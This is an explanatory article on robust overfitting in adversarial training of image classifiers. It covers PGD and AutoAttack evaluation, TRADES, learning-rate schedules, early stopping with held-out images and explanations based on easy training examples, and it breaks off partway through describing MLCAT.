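# Robust overfitting in adversarial training, and how data augmentation with weight averaging reduces it

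## Adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training trains image classifiers on deliberately altered images so that small changes to a picture do not change the classifier's answer. In robust overfitting, accuracy on altered images outside the training set starts to fall partway through training, while accuracy on altered training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this problem in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

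The interactive article *A Visual Tour to Empirical Neural Network Robustness* illustrates the purpose of adversarial training with a photograph of a cat from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attack changes each of the photograph's colour values by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the altered version looks almost the same as the original. An ordinary ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, misclassifies the photograph after one step of the attack. A ResNet-18 trained adversarially still classifies it as a cat after five steps, though with less confidence.

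Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The ordinary network in the article has a clean accuracy of 91.32% and a robust accuracy of 0.04%, while the adversarially trained network has 83.34% and 52.03%. Adversarial training therefore raised robust accuracy by 52 points and lowered clean accuracy by 8, but the network still misclassifies nearly half the test images under attack.

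### What the attacker may change

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adversarial example as an image that is close to a real one by some measure of distance but that the classifier gets wrong. The measure of distance is a rough substitute for "looks the same to a person", which nobody has managed to define in a usable way. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers noticed the alteration more than 80% of the time at 8/255, the most common setting in this field.

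A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels by 32 with three colours, so a computer stores it as a list *x* of 3,072 numbers, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The attacker adds a second list of numbers, δ. The perturbation set holds every δ that the rules allow:

$$S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

Here ε is the perturbation radius and *p* specifies the norm used to measure the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change in the image. Its usual radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which some papers write as 0.031. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its usual radius is 128/255.

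The ℓ2 radius of 128/255 is sixteen times the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, but it limits the combined change to all 3,072 values, while the ℓ∞ radius limits each value separately. An attacker who spreads the ℓ2 change evenly over the image can move each value by only about 2.3/255. The attacker could instead change a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Robust accuracies measured under the two norms are therefore not directly comparable.

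### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} \; \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \right]$$

θ stands for the network's weights, *f* for the network, *y* for the correct label and ℓ for the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The loss is normally cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem: find the allowed change that does the most damage. The outer minimisation is the trainer's: find weights for which even that damage is small on average. In practice the average runs over the training images.

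Solving the inner problem exactly is NP-hard, so in practice everyone approximates it, mostly with projected gradient descent (PGD). One PGD update is

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}_S\big(\delta + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y))\big)$$

where α is the step size. Suppose an image had only three values, on the 0 to 255 scale, with a radius of 8 and a step size of 2. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

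| | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change so far | +7 | −3 | 0 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.04 | −0.90 | +0.002 |
| Sign of the gradient | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Change after a step of 2 | +9 | −5 | +2 |
| Change after projection | +8 | −5 | +2 |

The gradient shows which way to move each value to raise the loss. Taking the sign discards the gradient's size, so the third value moves as far as the second although its gradient is 450 times smaller. This makes sense under the ℓ∞ rule, which limits each value separately, so moving one value less doesn't let another move further. Projection then returns the change to the allowed region, here by cutting +9 back to +8. The attack also keeps each altered value between 0 and 255. ℓ2 attacks usually divide the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and projection scales down the whole of δ if its length exceeds the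 limit.

PGD normally starts from a random point in *S*, and the number in a name like PGD-40 is the number of steps. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of the full size ε. Mądry and colleagues found FGSM too weak to train against at large radii, because their networks overfitted to the narrow range of images it produces and had no robustness to PGD. They also tested whether PGD's result depends on its starting point by running it from 100,000 random points for individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that following the cross-entropy gradient for longer would find little more, though it doesn't rule out a better attack of another kind.

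### Ordinary adversarial training and TRADES

Each step of ordinary adversarial training takes a batch of training images, often 128, and runs PGD on each image against the current weights. It then computes the cross-entropy loss on the altered images with their correct labels and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. The update treats δ as fixed, even though changing the weights would change the attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this simplification for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily.

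Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 7 PGD steps of size 2 at a radius of 8. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, used 10 steps and noted that training with fewer than 7 often produces a network that isn't robust but whose gradients mislead the attack. Each step needs another forward and backward pass through the network, so adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as normal training. Mądry and colleagues' wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

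TRADES is the main alternative loss. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, into two parts. The first comes from images the model misclassifies without any attack, and the second from images it classifies correctly but that lie so close to the decision boundary that an allowed change moves them across it. Reducing one part can increase the other. In the paper's toy example, the inputs lie on a line and the correct label alternates every ε. A classifier that gets every clean point right fails on every point under attack, while one that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time with or without an attack.

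The TRADES loss has a term for each part:

$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \, \max_{\delta \in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), f_\theta(x)\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image, which rewards correct answers. In the second term, D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. This term doesn't use the label *y*, so it penalises any change in the prediction under attack, whether or not the prediction was right. This pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The attack maximises the divergence and has to start from a slightly shifted image because the gradient at δ = 0 is zero.

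The weight β sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 1 and then to 5 on a ResNet-18. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 26.53% to 44.68% and then 50.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 87.01% and then 81.72%. Most of the robustness gain came from the first increase in β, and the second lowered clean accuracy by nearly as much as it raised robust accuracy.

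### Why a robust accuracy needs its attack

When one attack fails on an image, another may still succeed. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) state this formally in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, where any attack short of the best possible one gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The bound can be very loose. The table lists results at radius 0.031 for a single network, the TRADES model with β = 6, whose clean accuracy is 84.92%.

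| Attack | Robust accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 81.58% | Zhang and colleagues |
| DeepFool | 61.38% | Zhang and colleagues |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61% | Zhang and colleagues |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% | Zhang and colleagues |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% | Croce and Hein |
| MultiTargeted | 53.07% | Gowal and colleagues (2019) |

Fifty times as many PGD steps removed less than a fifth of a point. Changing the kind of attack removed more than three.

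*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings so that testers have nothing to tune. A model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

The first is a version of PGD that maximizes the cross-entropy loss and adjusts its step size automatically. It runs for 100 steps, starting with a step size of 2ε, and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

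The second attack runs the same procedure on a different loss, because cross-entropy has a weakness. A network's raw class scores, or logits, can be so large that the correct class gets a probability of almost exactly 1. The gradient then rounds to zero and PGD has nothing to follow. Multiplying every logit by a constant is enough to cause this, and it changes none of the network's decisions. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) cancels the scale:

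$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator of the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss compares the correct class's logit with the highest wrong-class logit, and the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn. One tested defence had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack and 41.16% under the targeted DLR attack.

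FAB, the third, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, again with nine target classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and uses only the network's output scores. Combining different attacks matters most on unusual networks. Against one defence, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack cut accuracy to 20.44%. The four together cut it to 18.50%, lower than any one alone, because different attacks succeeded on different images. The public leaderboard RobustBench also bases its scores on AutoAttack, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

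Researchers at DeepMind use a related test, AA+MT. It runs the self-adjusting PGD on cross-entropy and then on DLR, each with 5 restarts of 100 steps, and finishes with the MultiTargeted attack, with 10 restarts of 200 steps. MultiTargeted gives each restart one wrong class *t* and maximises the difference between that class's logit and the correct one's. Ordinary PGD targets whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, which may be one that can't overtake the correct class within the allowed radius. For this reason, PGD with two random starts succeeds 75% of the time in a three-class example from the 2019 MultiTargeted paper, while MultiTargeted always succeeds. This guarantee holds only for linear models, and the evidence for using MultiTargeted on deep networks is empirical.

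AA+MT leaves out two of AutoAttack's attacks, FAB and Square Attack, but the two tests give nearly the same results on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues (2020) reported 53.38% robust accuracy for Rice and colleagues' model under AA+MT, against 53.42% under AutoAttack. The gap can be wider on other datasets. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) lists a CIFAR-100 model at 30.67% under AA+MT and 30.03% under AutoAttack. A half-point difference between papers that use different tests therefore means little.

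### Datasets, networks and training runs

Most of the evidence on robust overfitting comes from five image collections.

| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Usual ℓ∞ radius | Usual ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 photographs, 32×32 pixels | 10 | 8/255 | 128/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 photographs, 32×32 pixels | 100 | 8/255 | 128/255 |
| SVHN | About 600,000 digits from photographs of house numbers | 10 | 8/255 | 128/255 |
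| TinyImageNet | A reduced version of ImageNet | 200 | 8/255 | – |
| ImageNet | Over a million photographs | 1,000 | 4/255 | 76/255 |

CIFAR-10 is the most used of the five datasets, partly because training on it takes little compute. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*), and CIFAR-100 has the same split. ImageNet is the closest to practical use. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) gives an example in which a small perturbation makes a network trained on ImageNet classify a golden retriever as a cabbage butterfly.

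The networks are mostly Wide ResNets, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) introduced in *Wide Residual Networks*. A residual network consists of blocks that each add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. In the name WRN-*n*-*k*, *n* is the number of convolutional layers and *k* is how many times wider the layers are than in the original design. WRN-28-10 has 28 layers at ten times the width, and about 36 million weights. WRN-70-16, the largest that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2020, has 267 million. Size matters more in adversarial training than in normal training. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

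An epoch is one pass through the training images, or about 390 weight updates on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. The learning rate scales each update, and the usual schedule cuts it abruptly. Rice and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues (2020) both divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150 of a 200-epoch run. Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 400 epochs and cut it once, two thirds of the way through.

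Researchers save checkpoints, copies of the weights at different moments, during training and later choose one to evaluate. Choosing by test accuracy would inflate the result, because part of the highest score would come from luck on those particular images. Both DeepMind papers therefore set aside 1,024 validation images that are used for neither training nor the final test. They pick the checkpoint with the highest PGD-40 accuracy on those images and only then run AA+MT on the full test set. Accuracy measured on so few validation images is imprecise. At a robust accuracy near 55%, random variation in which images are selected gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with 0.5 points for the 10,000 test images.

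## How to recognise robust overfitting and when to stop training

Long training rarely harms an ordinary image classifier, which can fit all its training images and still keep or improve its accuracy on new ones. The usual practice is therefore to train until the loss stops falling. Rice and colleagues found that this practice fails in adversarial training. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against PGD-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Robust accuracy on the test images reached 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate drop, at epoch 100, and then fell to 48.6% by the end of the run, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

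Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on all four datasets they tried and under both norms. The table shows accuracies, converted from the errors they report. "Best" is the highest robust test accuracy at any epoch, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Norm, radius | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall | Clean accuracy, best → final checkpoint |
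|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 | 89.8% → 90.0% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 | 92.8% → 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 | 86.1% → 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 | 88.7% → 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 | 52.7% → 54.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 | 62.5% → 60.1% |
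| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 | 63.0% → 49.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 3 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 | 59.9% → 36.8% |

The ImageNet falls in robust accuracy are the largest but also the hardest to interpret. Rice and colleagues continued training two pretrained networks from MadryLab's *robustness*, a software library for training and testing robust models. The ℓ∞ network's robust accuracy first rose from 33.6% to 37.3% and then fell, with large swings from epoch to epoch. Clean accuracy also fell, by 13.5 points under ℓ∞ and 23.1 under ℓ2, so the decline wasn't limited to robustness. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN runs are better evidence for a problem specific to robustness, because clean accuracy there rose slightly while robust accuracy fell.

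The "usual" ImageNet ℓ2 radius listed earlier, 76/255, comes from the main table of the published version of Rice and colleagues' paper, but the paper's text gives 128/255. Both are almost certainly misprints for 3, or 765/255. The paper's appendix describes an attack within a ball of radius 3, and the only adversarially trained ℓ2 model for ImageNet in MadryLab's library has that radius. The accuracies also support this. The library's model has a robust accuracy of 35.16% at radius 3 and 54.42% at radius 0.5, which is almost exactly 128/255. Rice and colleagues' best result of 37.0% is close to the accuracy at radius 3 and far too low for either of the smaller radii.

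### Which curves to plot

Recognising robust overfitting requires plotting clean and robust accuracy for each epoch, on both the training images and images outside the training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter's code repository, *robust overfitting* (2020), includes the full record of a shorter run that shows the pattern well. The run trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a PGD-10 attack at 8/255. The learning rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 60, and the run ends at epoch 109.

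| Epoch | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Robust test loss | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 46.0% | 47.2% | 1.41 | 73.4% |
| 60 | 52.3% | 51.7% | 1.27 | 79.8% |
| 64 | 56.3% | 52.6% | 1.25 | 81.1% |
| 79 | 60.1% | 50.7% | 1.34 | 82.0% |
| 94 | 62.0% | 49.7% | 1.41 | 82.2% |
| 109 | 63.9% | 48.1% | 1.50 | 83.3% |

Until the learning rate drops, robust accuracy is about the same on training and test images. Both jump in the first epoch at the lower rate. Training accuracy then climbs by another 11.6 points, while test accuracy peaks at epoch 64 and then falls by 4.5 points.

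Harmful overfitting starts when the test curve begins to fall while the training curve does not. A gap between the two curves isn't enough to diagnose it. At epoch 64 the gap was already 3.7 points, but the network's robustness on new images was at its highest so far.

Clean accuracy does not reveal robust overfitting, so it is a poor way to choose a checkpoint. In this run, the final epoch has the highest clean test accuracy of all 110 epochs but the lowest robust test accuracy since the learning-rate drop.

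The robust test loss is worth plotting as a fifth curve. By the last epoch, it is higher than just before the learning-rate drop, even though robust accuracy is also almost one percentage point higher. The loss is higher because the network makes slightly fewer mistakes under attack but is more confident in them, and cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes most.

### Telling a decline from noise

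Robust test accuracy also fluctuates from epoch to epoch. At the high learning rate, the same run went from 46.5% to 44.7% and then to 46.9% in consecutive epochs. After the learning rate dropped, the swings were smaller but still often exceeded one percentage point. At epoch 85, in the middle of the decline, accuracy rose by 1.1 points and then fell by 1.5. A change in a single epoch therefore doesn't show that overfitting has started or stopped.

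Noise also exaggerates the fall if one compares the best epoch with the last, because the best of many noisy values is partly luck. Averaging over several epochs reduces this effect. In this run, the best five consecutive epochs average 52.5% and the last five average 49.2%, a fall of 3.3 points instead of 4.5. Rice and colleagues averaged only the final figure in their table, so its falls are probably a little too large. This hardly matters on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, where the fall was 8.2 points and the final epochs varied by only about 0.4 points around their average. The 1.2-point fall on SVHN under ℓ2 is much less certain.

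### The role of the learning rate

Since the decline tends to follow a sudden cut in the learning rate, a gentler schedule might seem likely to prevent it. Rice and colleagues tested four on a ResNet-18:

- a cut of 0.01 every 50 epochs, over 500 epochs
- a straight line from 0.1 to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150
- a cosine curve from 0.1 to 0 over 200 epochs
- a cyclic schedule that rises to 0.2 over the first 80 epochs and then falls to 0

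The smoother schedules gave smoother curves, but robust overfitting still occurred with each of them, and each had a lower peak than the ordinary schedule with its abrupt cuts. The cyclic schedule came closest to avoiding overfitting, with its best checkpoint near the end of the run, but extending it to 300 epochs made both the best and the final checkpoint worse.

Adjusting the abrupt schedule helped only slightly. With the standard learning rate cut from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100, the ResNet-18 peaked at 53.3%. Cutting at epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90 gave peaks between 52.6% and 53.1%. Cutting to 0.006 raised the peak to 54.0%, while cutting to 0.05 lowered it to 50.7%. The 0.7-point gain is the best of a dozen variants, each judged on the test set, so part of it may be luck.

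The SVHN runs suggest that a low learning rate matters more than the cut. These runs started at a rate of 0.01, and robust accuracy began to fall before any cut, after only nine epochs in the ℓ2 run.

Robust overfitting may not appear in a short run. When a ResNet-18 was trained with TRADES, robust accuracy did not decline on the default 100-epoch schedule, but it did on the 200-epoch schedule. Rice and colleagues also trained a network against a single-step attack for 50 epochs on a cyclic schedule. It finished at 46.8% robust accuracy, about the same as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run (46.3%). Choosing a short schedule amounts to early stopping, but the number of epochs has to be right, because the network is undertrained with too few and overfits with too many.

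### Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training

Single-step training can fail in its own, much more sudden way, which Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, the one-step attack, and tested them with 50-step PGD at 8/255.

| FGSM training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start at zero, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
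| Same, with early stopping | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

FGSM from a zero start moves almost every colour value by exactly 8, and a step of 16 from a random start also pushes every change to the edge of the allowed range. Wong and colleagues concluded that the network overfits to this narrow set of images. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) disputes that explanation and argues that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation smaller on average, and a single gradient step is more accurate over a short distance. It also found that random starts don't prevent the collapse at larger radii.

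In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM and saw its accuracy under PGD-10 fall from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Pan repeated the run, saving the weights every 25 batches, and found that the main fall took about 75 batches, or a fifth of an epoch. Meanwhile, clean accuracy rose and the network still resisted the FGSM attack used in training. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD attack directions had fallen from 0.82 to 0.00, so FGSM no longer found the harmful perturbations.

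Attacking the training images distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting. After catastrophic overfitting, a stronger attack fools the network on training images as well as on new ones. Robust overfitting doesn't show up on training images. The ResNet-18 in the repository's record grew steadily more resistant to PGD-10 on them as its test accuracy fell. Running PGD on one batch of training images is therefore a quick check for catastrophic overfitting. The attack needs enough steps, because Pan found that measured accuracy under 3-step PGD rose to 86% as the network collapsed.

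A run can avoid the collapse and still overfit. Rice and colleagues found that FGSM training with a step of 10/255, the best setting in the table above, eventually collapsed when they trained to convergence with the abrupt schedule. A step of 7/255 prevented this, but robust test accuracy still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%. A weak training attack therefore does not cause robust overfitting.

### Double descent in network width

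Robust overfitting also seems to conflict with double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network gets larger. People often cite double descent to justify using very large networks and training them for a long time. Both make the model more flexible, so one might expect longer training to help eventually, as greater width does.

Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of depth 28 at widths from 1 to 20 and found that increasing the width and training for longer had opposite effects on robustness. Double descent appeared across widths, with networks wider than 5 becoming steadily more robust at the end of training as width increased. But at every width, the final checkpoint was less robust than the best one. Going from width 10 to width 20 raised the best robust accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2% and the final one from 48.6% to 51.2%. Using the best checkpoint instead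 of the final one at width 10 therefore gained 8.2 points, compared with the 2.6 points gained at the end of training by doubling the width.

### Early stopping with held-out images

Early stopping means keeping the weights from when robust accuracy peaked, rather than from the end of training. The figures so far come from checkpoints chosen by test accuracy, but Rice and colleagues showed that choosing them with a small validation set works nearly as well. The procedure on CIFAR-10 is as follows.

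1. Set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images and train on the rest.
2. After each epoch, attack the held-out images with PGD-10 and record the robust accuracy.
3. Save the weights whenever this accuracy is the highest so far.
4. Continue past the learning-rate drop until the validation curve has clearly turned down, or to the end of the schedule.
5. Evaluate the saved weights on the test set, once.

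With a ResNet-18, this gave 53.1% robust test accuracy, against 53.3% for the checkpoint chosen on the test set. The small gap is surprising because accuracy measured on 1,000 images is imprecise. It probably helps that every checkpoint is evaluated on the same images, so an unusually hard sample lowers all their scores together, and that the checkpoints around the peak perform similarly, so picking the wrong one lowers accuracy only slightly. In the repository's record, robust accuracy stays between 52.1% and 52.6% from epoch 63 to epoch 67.

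The fourth step needs care because a common rule in other kinds of training, stopping once accuracy hasn't improved for a set number of epochs, can end the run too early. In the repository's run, robust test accuracy reached 47.1% at epoch 34 and didn't exceed that until epoch 59. Stopping after 20 epochs without improvement would have ended the run just before the learning-rate drop and missed a gain of more than 5 points.

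*Robust overfitting* gives a simpler rule of thumb, that stopping one epoch after the drop is often best. In the paper's own record, this would have given 51.7% instead of 52.6%. The peak can also come much later. When Gowal and colleagues (2020) trained a WRN-28-10, validation accuracy peaked about 75 minutes into a 90-minute run, which is after the second learning-rate drop if all epochs took equally long. Using a validation set to decide when to stop is therefore safer than stopping at a fixed epoch.

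The procedure takes little computation. The repository's network took about 280 seconds to train for an epoch and 52 seconds to test on 10,000 images, so testing on 1,000 images each epoch would add about 2% to the training time, far less than stopping soon after the peak saves.

Stopping early usually lowers clean accuracy slightly. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the WRN-28-10's best checkpoint had 0.5 points less clean accuracy than the final one but 8.2 points more robust accuracy. For the ResNet-18 in the repository's record, clean accuracy was 2.2 points lower. On ImageNet, and on CIFAR-100 under ℓ2, the earlier checkpoint had higher clean and robust accuracy.

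Early stopping can recover the peak robust accuracy but cannot raise it, which is one reason researchers still study robust overfitting. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as a central failure mode of adversarial training that early stopping and weight averaging only partly alleviate.

### Penalties and augmentations that failed alone

If the network fits its training images too closely, the standard remedies for overfitting should help. Rice and colleagues tried several of them using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with PGD-10 at 8/255.

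Two of the remedies add a penalty on the network's weights *w* to the loss:

$$\text{ℓ1: } \lambda \sum_i |w_i| \qquad\qquad \text{ℓ2: } \lambda \sum_i w_i^2$$

These norms measure the size of the weights and are unrelated to the norm that limits the attacker. A larger coefficient λ keeps the weights closer to zero. The other two remedies alter the training images. Cutout blanks out a square patch. MixUp blends two images and their labels, and the parameter α controls how strongly it blends them. For each remedy, the table shows the setting that Rice and colleagues found worked best.

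| Remedy | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on 1,000 images | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.2 | 81.8% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% | 4.4 | 84.1% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% | 8.8 | 84.3% |
| Cutout, 14-pixel patch | 53.3% | 51.2% | 2.1 | 83.2% |
| MixUp, α = 1.4 | 53.7% | 50.9% | 2.8 | 76.7% |

For early stopping, "final" means the checkpoint selected using the validation images. None of the other remedies matched early stopping at the end of training. Combining them with early stopping didn't help much, since their best checkpoints are at most 0.4 points above the plain network's 53.3%, a difference smaller than the standard error of a test on 10,000 images.

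The ℓ2 row is uncertain because of more misprints, which remain in the published version of the paper. The main table gives the fall as 55.2, which repeats the final robust error. The fall should be 8.8, the difference between 55.2% and 46.4%. The appendix gives 8.8 but lists the final error as 51.4%. The best coefficient is 5·10⁻³ in a figure caption and 5·10⁻² in the text. Even with a final error of 51.4%, the ℓ2 penalty would be 4.5 points worse than early stopping, so these discrepancies don't change the conclusion.

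Neither penalty worked at any strength. Rice and colleagues tried four values of λ for ℓ1, each ten times the one before. With the two smaller values, robust accuracy still peaked and then declined. With the two larger ones, training and test accuracy stayed together throughout, but only because the network could no longer fit even the training images well. The ℓ2 penalty behaved the same way. A penalty strong enough to remove the decline left the network worse than one that would have overfitted but was stopped in time.

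The augmentations came closer to preventing robust overfitting. Larger Cutout patches slowed the decline in robust test accuracy, but it continued at every patch size from 2 to 20 pixels, on images 32 pixels wide. With MixUp, robust test accuracy was noisy but generally kept improving during training. MixUp removed much of the overfitting, but the resulting network was no more robust than one trained with early stopping, and its final clean accuracy was about 5 points lower.

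These results cover one small network on one dataset, and they mostly test each remedy on its own. In 2021 Rebuffi and colleagues made augmentation work against robust overfitting by also averaging the weights, so the results here don't show that augmentation is useless. Rice and colleagues found one exception, additional images labelled by another classifier, which raised the best robust accuracy to 59.8%.

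### Whether plain training matches TRADES

Early stopping also changed how researchers judged newer training methods. In the original papers, TRADES beat plain adversarial training by almost 11 points under 20-step PGD (56.6% against 45.8%), which looked like a large improvement in the loss function.

Rice and colleagues found that much of TRADES's advantage over plain adversarial training came from when training stopped. The published TRADES code trains for 76 epochs and cuts the learning rate at epoch 75, so it stops almost exactly when robust accuracy peaks. When they ran TRADES for 200 epochs, its robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%. When they also stopped plain adversarial training early, its best checkpoint reached 57.7% under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, slightly more than TRADES. They concluded that early stopping could match the gains of almost all recent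 improvements on plain adversarial training.

Gowal and colleagues (2020) disagreed. They trained WRN-28-10 networks with TRADES and with plain adversarial training in the same software, stopped both early using validation images, and tested them with AA+MT. TRADES reached 51.91% robust accuracy, while ten networks with plain adversarial training averaged 50.80%, with a spread of 0.23 points. The TRADES result is well outside the normal variation between plain runs, although it comes from a single network, the better of two on the validation images. The lead was about the same, 59.45% against 58.41%, when both methods had additional training images.

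This comparison is fairer because Rice and colleagues picked their checkpoints on the test set and used only PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which can overstate robustness by different amounts for different networks. Details of the training code can matter even more. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* lists several settings that differ between the TRADES code and Rice and colleagues' code, including the weight decay and the random start of the attack, and reports that such differences can shift robust accuracy by about 5 points. That is several times the disputed gap, so only a comparison within one code base can resolve the dispute.

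TRADES thus seems to have a real advantage of about one point in robust accuracy, but it lowers clean accuracy by about two points (82.74% against 84.85% in Gowal and colleagues' runs). Rice and colleagues were wrong that the advantage disappears completely, but correct that stopping at the right time matters far more than the choice between these two losses.

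## Causes found in the training examples and their labels

Early stopping avoids the decline in robust accuracy but doesn't reveal its cause. To find the cause, several groups changed the training images or their labels and checked whether the decline went away. They proposed different explanations, but each has to account for the effect of the perturbation radius.

### How the decline depends on the radius

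Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at seven ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 10/255 and attacked the test images at the same radius used in training. As training continued, robust test accuracy declined clearly at large radii but not at small ones. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, also found only a weak decline at 2/255 and a stronger one as the radius rose to 8/255. Above 8/255, the decline in percentage points became smaller again.

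| Training radius | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall | Fall as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 10% |

Robust accuracy falls less at very large radii, which Wei and colleagues take as a sign that robust overfitting eases there. But its peak is also lower at those radii, and the network loses about a tenth of its best robust accuracy in all three cases. The evidence that the decline grows up to 8/255 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it eases afterwards.

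### Easy examples and MLCAT

Yu, Han and colleagues noticed that at small radii most training images have a small loss under attack, while at large radii some losses are small and others large. They therefore tried removing each group of images at a radius of 8/255. Robust accuracy still declined when they removed the large-loss images at epoch 100, just before the decline normally starts, but not when they removed the small-loss images from the beginning of training. They concluded that small-loss images, which the attack is too weak to make difficult, cause the decline.

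"Small loss" is a broad category here. The threshold for CIFAR-10 is 1.5, which means the network gives the correct class a probability of about 22% under attack. Nearly every image the network classifies correctly is below this threshold, and so are some that it gets wrong.

A further experiment separated images whose loss was already small before the learning-rate drop from those whose loss became small afterwards. The second group caused most of the decline, which matters for comparing the explanations because these images weren't easy from the start.

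Removing small-loss images also shrinks the training set, which harms robustness. Yu, Han and colleagues therefore proposed minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), which keeps these images in each batch but raises their loss.

1. Attack every image as usual and compute its loss ℓᵢ.
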